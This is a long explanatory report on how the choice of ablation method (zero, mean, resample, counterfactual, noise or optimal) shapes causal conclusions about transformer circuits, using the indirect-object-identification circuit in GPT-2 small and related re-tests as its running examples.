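# Do different ablation methods ask different causal questions about a neural network, or only add noise?

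## What is an ablation, and how is it used to test a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In ablation, one of its standard tools, a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one internal part with something else, and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour mostly disappears, the part presumably contributed to it.

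Researchers can't simply remove part of a network, though, because later parts need some number as input. They have to supply a replacement: zero, an average, a value recorded on other text, random noise, or a constant found by optimisation. The result often depends on which replacement they choose. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on an image model, lists the replacement value among the choices that studies often leave implicit, along with the metric and the set of inputs that supplies the replacement. Researchers disagree about what this dependence means. Each replacement may test a different causal hypothesis, or there may be one hypothesis that most replacements test badly.

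### A transformer as a sum and as a graph

Most of the experiments study transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately.

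*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design as a shared "residual stream". Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token; a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total.

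The sum makes ablation easy to carry out. A head's output is one term in the sum, so a researcher can replace it while the rest of the computation runs as before. The same is true of an MLP block, a single neuron, or a single direction in the vector space. A "component" can be any of these, and its "activation" is its value on a given input.

One can also draw the computation as a graph whose nodes are the components. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so every node has an incoming edge from every node in the layers before it. An intervention can replace a node's output for all later components or, by changing the value on a single edge, for only one of them. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that its proposers claim produces some behaviour, and everything outside it is its complement.

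### Ablation as an intervention

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the ablation of everything outside a circuit $C$ as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C.$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the input, $a$ an activation and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement. The operator $do$, from causal inference, marks a value that the experimenter sets in place of the one the model would have produced. Components upstream of the intervention keep their values, and the model recomputes everything downstream.

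Causal language fits ablation experiments better than it fits experiments in most sciences. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats a run of the model as a deterministic causal system whose only outside variable is the prompt. The experimenter can repeat the run with one value changed and every other condition the same, so for a given prompt and replacement value $\tilde{a}$, they can compute the causal effect instead of estimating it. Researchers disagree about which $\tilde{a}$ to choose and what the resulting effect shows about the component.

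To turn the effect into a measure of importance, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation loss gap

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M),$$

where $A$ is a component, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the model with $A$ ablated, and $P$ is the average loss on the task, measured against the full model's own predictions and not against the correct answers. In their experiments the loss is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The full model then scores exactly zero, and $\Delta$ is the average divergence that the ablation causes.

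### The running example: which name comes next?

The test case that recurs throughout this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

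Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the name that appears twice. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Because the metric compares only these two names, it would not change if both logits fell by the same amount, even if the model lost most of its confidence that a name comes next.

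A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. "Duplicate token" heads detect the repetition. "S-inhibition" heads pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers "name mover" heads away from the repeated name. The name movers attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Some of the remaining heads support this process, and two make the correct answer less likely.

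To ablate heads on this task, the researchers also needed sentences without the crucial information, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These "ABC" prompts keep the same grammar, but no name repeats, so no single completion is correct.

### What researchers put in the component's place

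At the end of the Mary and John sentence, a name mover head adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". There are six common ways to remove that contribution.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces the head's output vector with zeros, so the head adds nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments, while acknowledging that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Wang and colleagues shared this concern, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of fixed offset, which zeroing also removes. They found zero ablation noisy in practice.

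Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average over a stated set of inputs, called the reference distribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The name mover's average output over many prompts with different names might still signal that some name comes next, but it no longer favours "Mary".

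The choice of reference distribution matters as much as the averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. They also averaged within each template to preserve information about each word's grammatical role.

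Resample ablation replaces the head's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random and independently of the current one. The head might then output "Alice" even though the current sentence doesn't contain that name. A single draw provides little information, so researchers average the loss over many draws.

Counterfactual ablation also takes the activation from another input, but one matched to the original. For the Mary and John sentence, the match is the same sentence with three unrelated names. Someone has to construct a match for every prompt, which is easy for templates but can be hard or impossible for less structured behaviour, as Li and Janson point out.

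Gaussian-noise ablation corrupts the input instead of swapping it for another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual method, which comes from 2022 work on how models recall facts. Researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, with a spread three times the standard deviation of token vectors in general, and run the model on the result. They then restore clean activations one component at a time to find out which of them brings back the answer.

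Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's output closest to the original, on average over the task. No formula gives this constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method developers use to train the networks themselves.

| Ablation | Replacement $\tilde{a}$ on input $x$ | Does $\tilde{a}$ depend on $x$? |
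|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ | No |
| Resample | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn independently from $D$ | No |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the matched input | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x + \varepsilon)$, with noise $\varepsilon$ on the key token vectors | Yes |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M_A(X, a), M(X))$ | No |

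In the table, $D$ is the reference distribution, $A(x)$ is the component's activation on $x$, $L$ is the loss, and $M_A(X, a)$ is the model's output on $X$ with the component set to $a$. Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input, and "partial" if it can still carry some information about that input. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so counterfactual ablation is partial by design. (Wang and colleagues' averages within a template also leave a little behind, namely which template the prompt came from.)

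Papers use these names differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for the matched-prompt version. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat it as another name for activation patching, the general practice of replacing activations with others. A reader comparing two studies of "resample ablation" should check whether the second input was random or matched.

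### Ablating the circuit and ablating everything else

Researchers can test a proposed circuit in two ways. They can ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit was necessary for it. They can also ablate everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the circuit was sufficient for it, at least with the replacement values used in the rest of the model.

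Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. Suppose a component gives the right output only when it receives signals from both A and B (an AND gate). Ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so a sweep that ablates components one at a time finds both. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), ablating only one changes nothing because the other still works. The sweep then finds neither, although the model uses both.

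The IOI circuit contains something close to an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads began moving the name instead, and the researchers called eight of them "backup name movers". This is an instance of self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and the behaviour partly survives. Ablation can then underestimate how much a component matters, as Ahmad and colleagues note, so a small effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

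A researcher can also run either test in reverse, by giving the model a corrupted prompt and restoring clean activations. Miller and colleagues point out that clean values restored at the circuit's nodes also travel along edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit on a clean prompt blocks that route, so the two procedures are not equivalent.

### The 87% result

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating its complement. Their procedure went roughly as follows:

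1. For each template and each word position, compute every head's average output on ABC prompts.
2. Run GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt. Wherever a head at a given position lies outside the circuit, replace its output with that average. Let the circuit's heads compute as usual.
3. Record the logit difference, and average it over many IOI prompts.

They call the match between this average and the full model's average faithfulness. Miller and colleagues express it as the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

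$$100 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]},$$

where $d_M(x)$ is the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, $d_F(x)$ is the logit difference with the complement ablated, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts. A score of 100 means that the circuit separates the names as strongly as the full model does, on average. Nothing in the formula caps the score at 100: if some ablated heads had been pushing against the right answer, the circuit can beat the model it came from.

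The full model's average was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The circuit's heads, counted only at the positions where they are used, make up only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The other 98.9% still supplied their ABC averages, including any information those averages carry about grammar and about a name coming next. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP block in place. The 87% is a result for this whole setup, and Miller and colleagues later got quite different percentages for the same circuit by changing parts of the setup.

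Different circuits can also score highly on the same task. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer. The cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they preferred. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same set of heads is removed from both. Their circuit passed when they chose the sets at random or by type of head. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference.

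### Where the methods came from

Researchers had to decide what to put in place of a missing part of a network's input before the same question arose in circuit research. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and watched how an image classifier's output changed, to find out whether the classifier relied on the object or on its surroundings. By 2020 there were dozens of similar methods. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 of them into a framework that defines each method by three choices, the first of which is how to remove a feature. Some methods insert a neutral value, some average over many possible values, and some train a separate model that never had the feature. Li and Janson trace zero, mean, noise and resample ablation to this work on inputs.

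Researchers then applied the same methods inside language models, at first mostly by setting values to zero. Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, fixed each unit of a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to zero, one at a time, and tested whether the network still matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. Two units stood out, one that mattered only for plural subjects and one only for singular. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off attention heads in translation and text-classification models by multiplying their outputs by zero. Both papers came before the 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist that Arora credits with the first zero ablation in *The Hittite problem*, an informal tour of the methods. Arora may still be right about the community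 that now does circuit analysis.

An input photograph with a grey square on it is still a photograph, but replacing activations inside a network is more disruptive. The activations in one layer almost determine one another, so, as Li and Janson observe, nearly any replacement produces a combination of values that never occurred in training. We therefore can't choose an ablation just by checking whether it keeps the activations within the training distribution, because strictly speaking almost no ablation does.

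### Two positions

Miller and colleagues argue that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In their view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they take that as given and ask only how the model picks the name. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly measures how a reported effect changes with the replacement, without assuming that one circuit holds for all replacements.

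Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. Among all total ablations, optimal ablation gives the smallest loss, so they regard it as the canonical choice for measuring importance. They attribute the extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation to "spoofing", the insertion of false or inconsistent information, rather than to "deletion", the removal of what the component had contributed.

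## How much do results change when only the ablation changes?

Miller and colleagues base their case for tying the task to the ablation on three circuits that other researchers had published. They kept the same components in each circuit, changed how they ablated the rest of the model, and recomputed the score.

Changing the ablation method can change scores, reorder components by importance, or overturn a conclusion. These effects don't always occur together. A score can fall by half while the same head still ranks first, and a small change in score can undermine the claim that a circuit matches the full model.

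### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues count six choices that define an ablation experiment. The last column of the table lists the choices Wang and colleagues made to get their 87% figure for the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Main options | IOI circuit, 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
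| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, activation from another input | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Ablate on a clean prompt, or restore clean activations on a corrupted one | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two made the same six choices of method. Three of the seven restored clean activations and four ablated them. Only Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. Even the closest studies differed in one choice. Hanna and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small picks a later year, ablated whole paths at all token positions. Conmy and colleagues' work on automated circuit discovery differed from Hanna's only in ablating single edges, and Nanda and colleagues' study of sports facts differed from it only in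 ablating at specific positions. So a faithfulness score from one of these papers isn't directly comparable with a score from another.

### Three circuits, tested again

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which lets the circuit's heads use connections that the proposed circuit excludes. Miller and colleagues ablated those edges too, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit outperformed the full model. They found this concerning because this variant best represents what Wang and colleagues had proposed.

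They then replaced the mean with activations from a single ABC prompt, which contains three unrelated names. They call this resample ablation, but in this report's terms it is counterfactual ablation, because the corrupted prompts share the original's template. Scores fell systematically, and the drop was statistically significant for nodes ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, lowered the scores again. Across the variants, scores ranged from above 100% to below 0%, where a negative score means the ablated model ranks the wrong name above the correct one. The score also depended on how many prompts went into the mean and on the order of averaging.

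The second circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak found it in 2023 in a four-layer, attention-only transformer. They tested it by ablating nodes at all token positions, although the circuit specifies both edges and positions. The correct name got the highest logit 58% of the time with the circuit and 56% with the full model, which looks like an almost perfect match.

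With edge ablation, the result depended heavily on the replacement value, and mean ablation gave much higher scores than counterfactual ablation. Miller and colleagues think that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit significantly less after an edge-level counterfactual test, and perhaps more after an edge-level mean test. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions also had a large effect, and the resulting low scores suggest that the circuit does significant computation at positions its description omits. This counts against the description regardless of the replacement value.

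The third circuit is from Pythia-2.8B, a mid-sized open model, and is for identifying whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy was 0%, whether they ablated the whole model or only the parts outside the circuit.

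Accuracy was 0% because the second athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement activations carried evidence for a particular wrong answer. A model with no information about the athlete would have been right a third of the time. The result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit. But the two ablations have different floors, one at chance and the other at 0%, so 20% accuracy would be below the first and well above the second.

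### How far the size of an effect can move

All three re-tests fixed the components in advance, so only the scores could change. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) did the same, picking attention neurons at random and ablating more and more of them. It compared zero, mean and resample ablation with the paper's own method, "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. The experiment covered two models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in masked words (RoBERTa) and one that classifies images (ViT).

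These are the accuracies, in percent, after they had ablated half the attention neurons:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

The three constants give results within about four points of one another, and on ViT the differences are not statistically significant. Resampling does far more damage, especially in the language models. But no method did the least damage in every model and regime. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, zero ablation gave the highest accuracy (11.2%, against 6.4% for peak ablation), while resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method.

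Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations for resampling from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, and for images from random pixels. A circuit study would normally draw them from prompts for the same task, which should be a milder intervention, so these resample figures may not apply there. But resampling can greatly increase the loss in that setting too. Li and Janson searched for a good IOI circuit separately under each ablation, and the best circuit they found had a loss of 0.26 under mean ablation and 1.78 under resample ablation.

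Sometimes the choice of ablation method barely changes the results. A short appendix on ablation types in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for grade-school mathematics problems.

Replacing the outputs of those heads with zeros reduced performance on the problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with mean values reduced it by 36.3%. That difference is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by only about 6%. Either ablation method would have been enough to support the claim in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that a handful of heads carries much of this ability.

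### Which components come out on top

A circuit search usually begins by ranking components, so a different ranking can lead to a different circuit. Zhang and Nanda looked for such differences by restoring clean activations after corrupting a key token in one of two ways, either adding Gaussian noise to it or replacing it with a similar token (a counterfactual ablation).

On the IOI task, they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads, but it also detected a duplicate token head that replacement had missed. All the detected heads belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but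 each method missed some of the heads in it.

Noise also changed the sign of one effect. According to Wang and colleagues' evidence, head 10 in the first layer helps detect the repeated name. The head appeared to make the model worse at the task under noise, but not under token replacement.

Changing which words were corrupted also changed the results. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the other two name positions and left the second mention of the repeated name alone, they found all three name movers with almost every variant of the method. A reader who knows only that a paper used "counterfactual ablation" or "Gaussian noise" therefore can't predict which heads it will find.

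Zhang and Nanda's second comparison on GPT-2 small used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. Measured by logit difference, noise and replacement each flagged five heads as helpful, three of which were the same. Noise also flagged three heads as harmful, while replacement flagged none. Given this overlap, the paper's description of the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint seems too strong. On the Python documentation task, both methods found the two heads that move the parameter name to the end of the prompt, under all three metrics. The strongest components seem more likely than the others to be found whichever method is used.

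The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter unusually much in GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in judging various grammatical constructions, once with zeros and once with means. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the first five models, average activations were close to zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same values. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. Because so much circuit work used GPT-2 small, readers of the early literature may overestimate how much this choice matters in other models.

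The choice of ablation still matters in newer models. In preliminary experiments on reasoning models, *Thinking Sparks!* found that practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study used zero ablation instead, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows how the choice of ablation affects whole circuits. It ran one search method, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, with several replacement values, and scored every resulting circuit under counterfactual ablation. A score of zero means a perfect match to the model across circuit sizes, and a random circuit for GPT-2 on IOI scores 0.75. The circuit found with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation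 and 0.30 for a simplified version of optimal ablation. On Qwen-2.5 the three scores were nearly equal, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

Counterfactual ablation had an advantage here because its search and the test used the same replacement. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. In that model, the search recovered the true edges slightly better with mean ablation (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with counterfactual ablation (0.73), the reverse of the GPT-2 order. The GPT-2 gap is therefore good evidence that the choice of replacement changes which edges the search selects, but weak evidence about which selection is closer to the truth.

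### When the conclusion changes

The clearest early case concerns factual recall. Work from 2022 had used Gaussian noise to argue that language models retrieve facts in their early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They either added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" or replaced it with a comparable subject, such as the Colosseum.

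Noise reproduced the clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was no longer prominent, and across window sizes the highest value under noise was two to five times that under replacement. With only the replacement results, a researcher would have had much less reason to say that the model stores facts in a particular place.

On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, replacement gave a sharper concentration than noise, by up to a factor of four, so noise does not always exaggerate localisation. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. No fixed correction would therefore turn one method's results into the other's.

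Similar reversals occur in recent models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that fewer connections carry a given behaviour, and uses counterfactual ablation for all its circuits. When the same circuits for the Python documentation task were tested with mean ablation, those in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. For the first two models, whether the circuit counts as sufficient would depend on the ablation method, and a researcher could not have predicted from the task alone which models' circuits would fail under mean ablation.

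The two standard tests of a circuit, sufficiency and necessity, can also disagree about which heads matter. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) selects attention heads to help adapt models to languages with little training data, and normally tests them with mean ablation. Faithfulness scores varied more in a check with zero ablation. The sufficiency test keeps one set of heads and zeroes the rest. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" did better on this test than the selected circuit in several languages. But in the necessity test, zeroing the comparison set did much less harm than zeroing the circuit.

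The choice of replacement can also hide part of a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have very few connections, found that mean ablation led to much more complete circuits than swapping activations between matched prompts. In one programming task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name. Swapping activations between them left the name intact, so the resulting circuit left out the part that copies the name to the end of the prompt. That circuit could pass the matched-prompt test without being able to do the whole task.

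Other conclusions have stayed the same when only the ablation method changed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models given example sums whose answers are all one too high, from which the models learn to add one to their own answers. Ablating the heads thought to add the one returned the model to ordinary arithmetic, with accuracy falling to 0% on the shifted answers and rising to 100% on the normal answers. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt all gave exactly this result. The main findings of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also held under both zero and mean ablation.

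Ablating a few heads with a large effect is a less demanding test than ablating nearly everything outside a small circuit, which may explain some of the contrast. In *Circuit Condensation*, the untrained models' circuits that held up under other replacements generally kept most of the connections. This fits the idea that sensitivity to the choice of replacement grows with the number of edges ablated. But it can't be the full explanation, since Zhang and Nanda restored single heads and still got different lists.

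## What question does each ablation ask?

Under the first position, most of these differences are a matter of definition. Two experiments that insert different values at the same place measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

In causal inference, such a quantity is called an estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define it as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator as the procedure that approximates it from data. They want researchers to name the estimand before making a claim, because "circuit" and "mechanism" can stand for different estimands in different papers. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, they accept this as an effect "for the chosen ablation" on the tested prompts, but not as proof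 that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

### The quantity behind each method

The ablation loss gap turns into a different formula for each replacement. Let $T$ be the distribution of task prompts, from which we draw $X$, and let $D$ be the reference distribution, from which we independently draw $X'$. The full model has zero loss against its own predictions, so only the ablated model's loss remains:

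| Ablation | Loss gap | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mathbb{E}_{X}\, L(M_A(X, 0), M(X))$ | Everything the component adds | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X}\, L(M_A(X, \mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]), M(X))$ | What varies over $D$ | What is constant over $D$ |
| Resample | $\mathbb{E}_{X, X'}\, L(M_A(X, A(X')), M(X))$ | The link to the current prompt | What is constant over $D$, plus the details of some other prompt |
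| Counterfactual | $\mathbb{E}_{X}\, L(M_A(X, A(\pi(X))), M(X))$ | What differs between the prompt and its match | What the two prompts share |
| Gaussian noise | $\mathbb{E}_{X, \varepsilon}\, L(M_A(X, A(X + \varepsilon)), M(X))$ | What the noise makes unreadable in the key tokens | Information from the other tokens |
| Optimal | $\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L(M_A(X, a), M(X))$ | All dependence on the prompt | The single constant that serves the task best |

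Mean and resample ablation can use the same reference prompts and still differ, because the averaging happens at different stages. In mean ablation, the researcher averages the activations from those prompts and runs the rest of the model on the average, while in resample ablation they run the rest of the model on each activation separately and average the losses.

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, but it is not necessarily neutral. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and can therefore send later components a strong signal. On the same reasoning, the mean is the most general guess at a withheld value. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. One possible reason is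 that units in these networks often output zero, so later layers receive many zeros even without ablation.

Some studies state which of these quantities they measure. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablations to answer the question "What happens if this discovered head group is completely turned off?" The paper doesn't claim that zero is the only correct replacement. Finding out which information the heads carry about a particular problem would require a different experiment.

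### The mean of what?

The effect that mean ablation estimates depends on which prompts go into the mean. For a name mover head in the IOI circuit, an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that one name occurs twice, which is why Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts. An average over random web pages would keep almost nothing about the task, so ablating with it would remove nearly the same information as zero ablation.

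The researcher also has to decide which token positions to average over. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position, but IOI prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Wang and colleagues had instead averaged within each sentence template, though both papers call their procedure mean ablation.

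These choices don't always matter much. When Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task, the average loss gap was 0.0405 using means over the task's own prompts and 0.0412 using means over prompts containing unrelated names. But an average over 156 components could hide larger differences in a few of them, and Wang and colleagues ablated nearly all the heads at once rather than one at a time.

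### Two components, five ablations

A small example shows that the disagreement can be exact. Component $A$ is 1 or 3 with equal chance, and the model outputs $A^2$, which is 1 or 9. The loss is the squared error against the intact output. In a second model, component $B$ is always 3, and the output is $B^2 = 9$.

| Ablation | Value put in place of $A$ | Ablated output | Loss gap for $A$ | Loss gap for $B$ |
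|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | $(1 + 81)/2 = 41$ | 81 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | $(9 + 25)/2 = 17$ | 0 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 1 or 9 | $(0 + 64)/2 = 32$ | 0 |
| Counterfactual swap | The value $A$ doesn't have | 9 or 1 | 64 | 0 |
| Best constant | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | 5 | 16 | 0 |

Under zero ablation $B$ matters about twice as much as $A$, but under every other method only $A$ matters. The table has no sampling error, since every number is an exact average over all the cases. Unlimited data would therefore give the same five results for $A$ and the same reversal between $A$ and $B$.

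We can derive the five numbers from the intact output, which has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. Any constant that makes the output $c$ has a loss gap of $16 + (c - 5)^2$, which gives 41 for zero, 17 for the mean and 16 for the best constant. Resampling replaces the output with an independent draw from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference is twice the variance, or 32. The swap always inserts the wrong value, so its loss gap is the squared difference between 1 and 9, or 64.

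The methods would still disagree without the squaring inside the model. If the outputs were $A$ and $B$, the gaps for $A$ would be 5 (zero), 1 (mean), 2 (resample), 4 (swap) and 1 (best constant). The mean and the best constant now coincide, as Li and Janson show they must when the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error. The other three gaps differ from theirs and from one another. $B$ would have a gap of 9 under zero ablation and 0 under the other methods, so the ranking of $A$ and $B$ would still reverse.

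The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference distribution used to compute the mean. Suppose $B$ is 3 on every task prompt but averages 1 over ordinary text. Replacing $B$ with its mean over task prompts changes nothing, while replacing it with its mean over ordinary text changes the output from 9 to 1, which gives a loss gap of 64.

Whether $B$ is important depends on the question. $B$ doesn't make the output vary from prompt to prompt, but it is needed to rebuild the output from as few parts as possible, because without it the output is 0 instead of 9.

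### A model whose circuit is known

Miller and colleagues found the same disagreement in X-Proportion, a tiny transformer built with Tracr. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the model's algorithm in advance. At each position, X-Proportion outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

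One edge in this model runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the token positions from that edge, and these are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input therefore preserves the positional information and leaves the output unchanged, while replacing it with zeros destroys that information and makes the output wrong. So the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, like component $B$.

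This had already caused confusion. In their work on automated circuit discovery, Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation. But the three discovery algorithms they tested all used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses a sequence. They had also changed two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of nodes, so the replacement value may not explain all of the improvement.

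Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". The zero-ablation circuit is the right one if working out positions is part of the task, and the resampling circuit is the right one if it isn't. No further experiment on the model could settle whether working out positions is part of the task, because everyone already agrees on how the model works.

Results from ordinary language models are harder to interpret. In one such model, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to keep good performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The extra components could be making a constant contribution that mean ablation preserves, as in X-Proportion. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their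 normal range. Both explanations predict larger circuits under zero ablation, so we can't tell from this result which is right.

### Is deciding to output a name part of the task?

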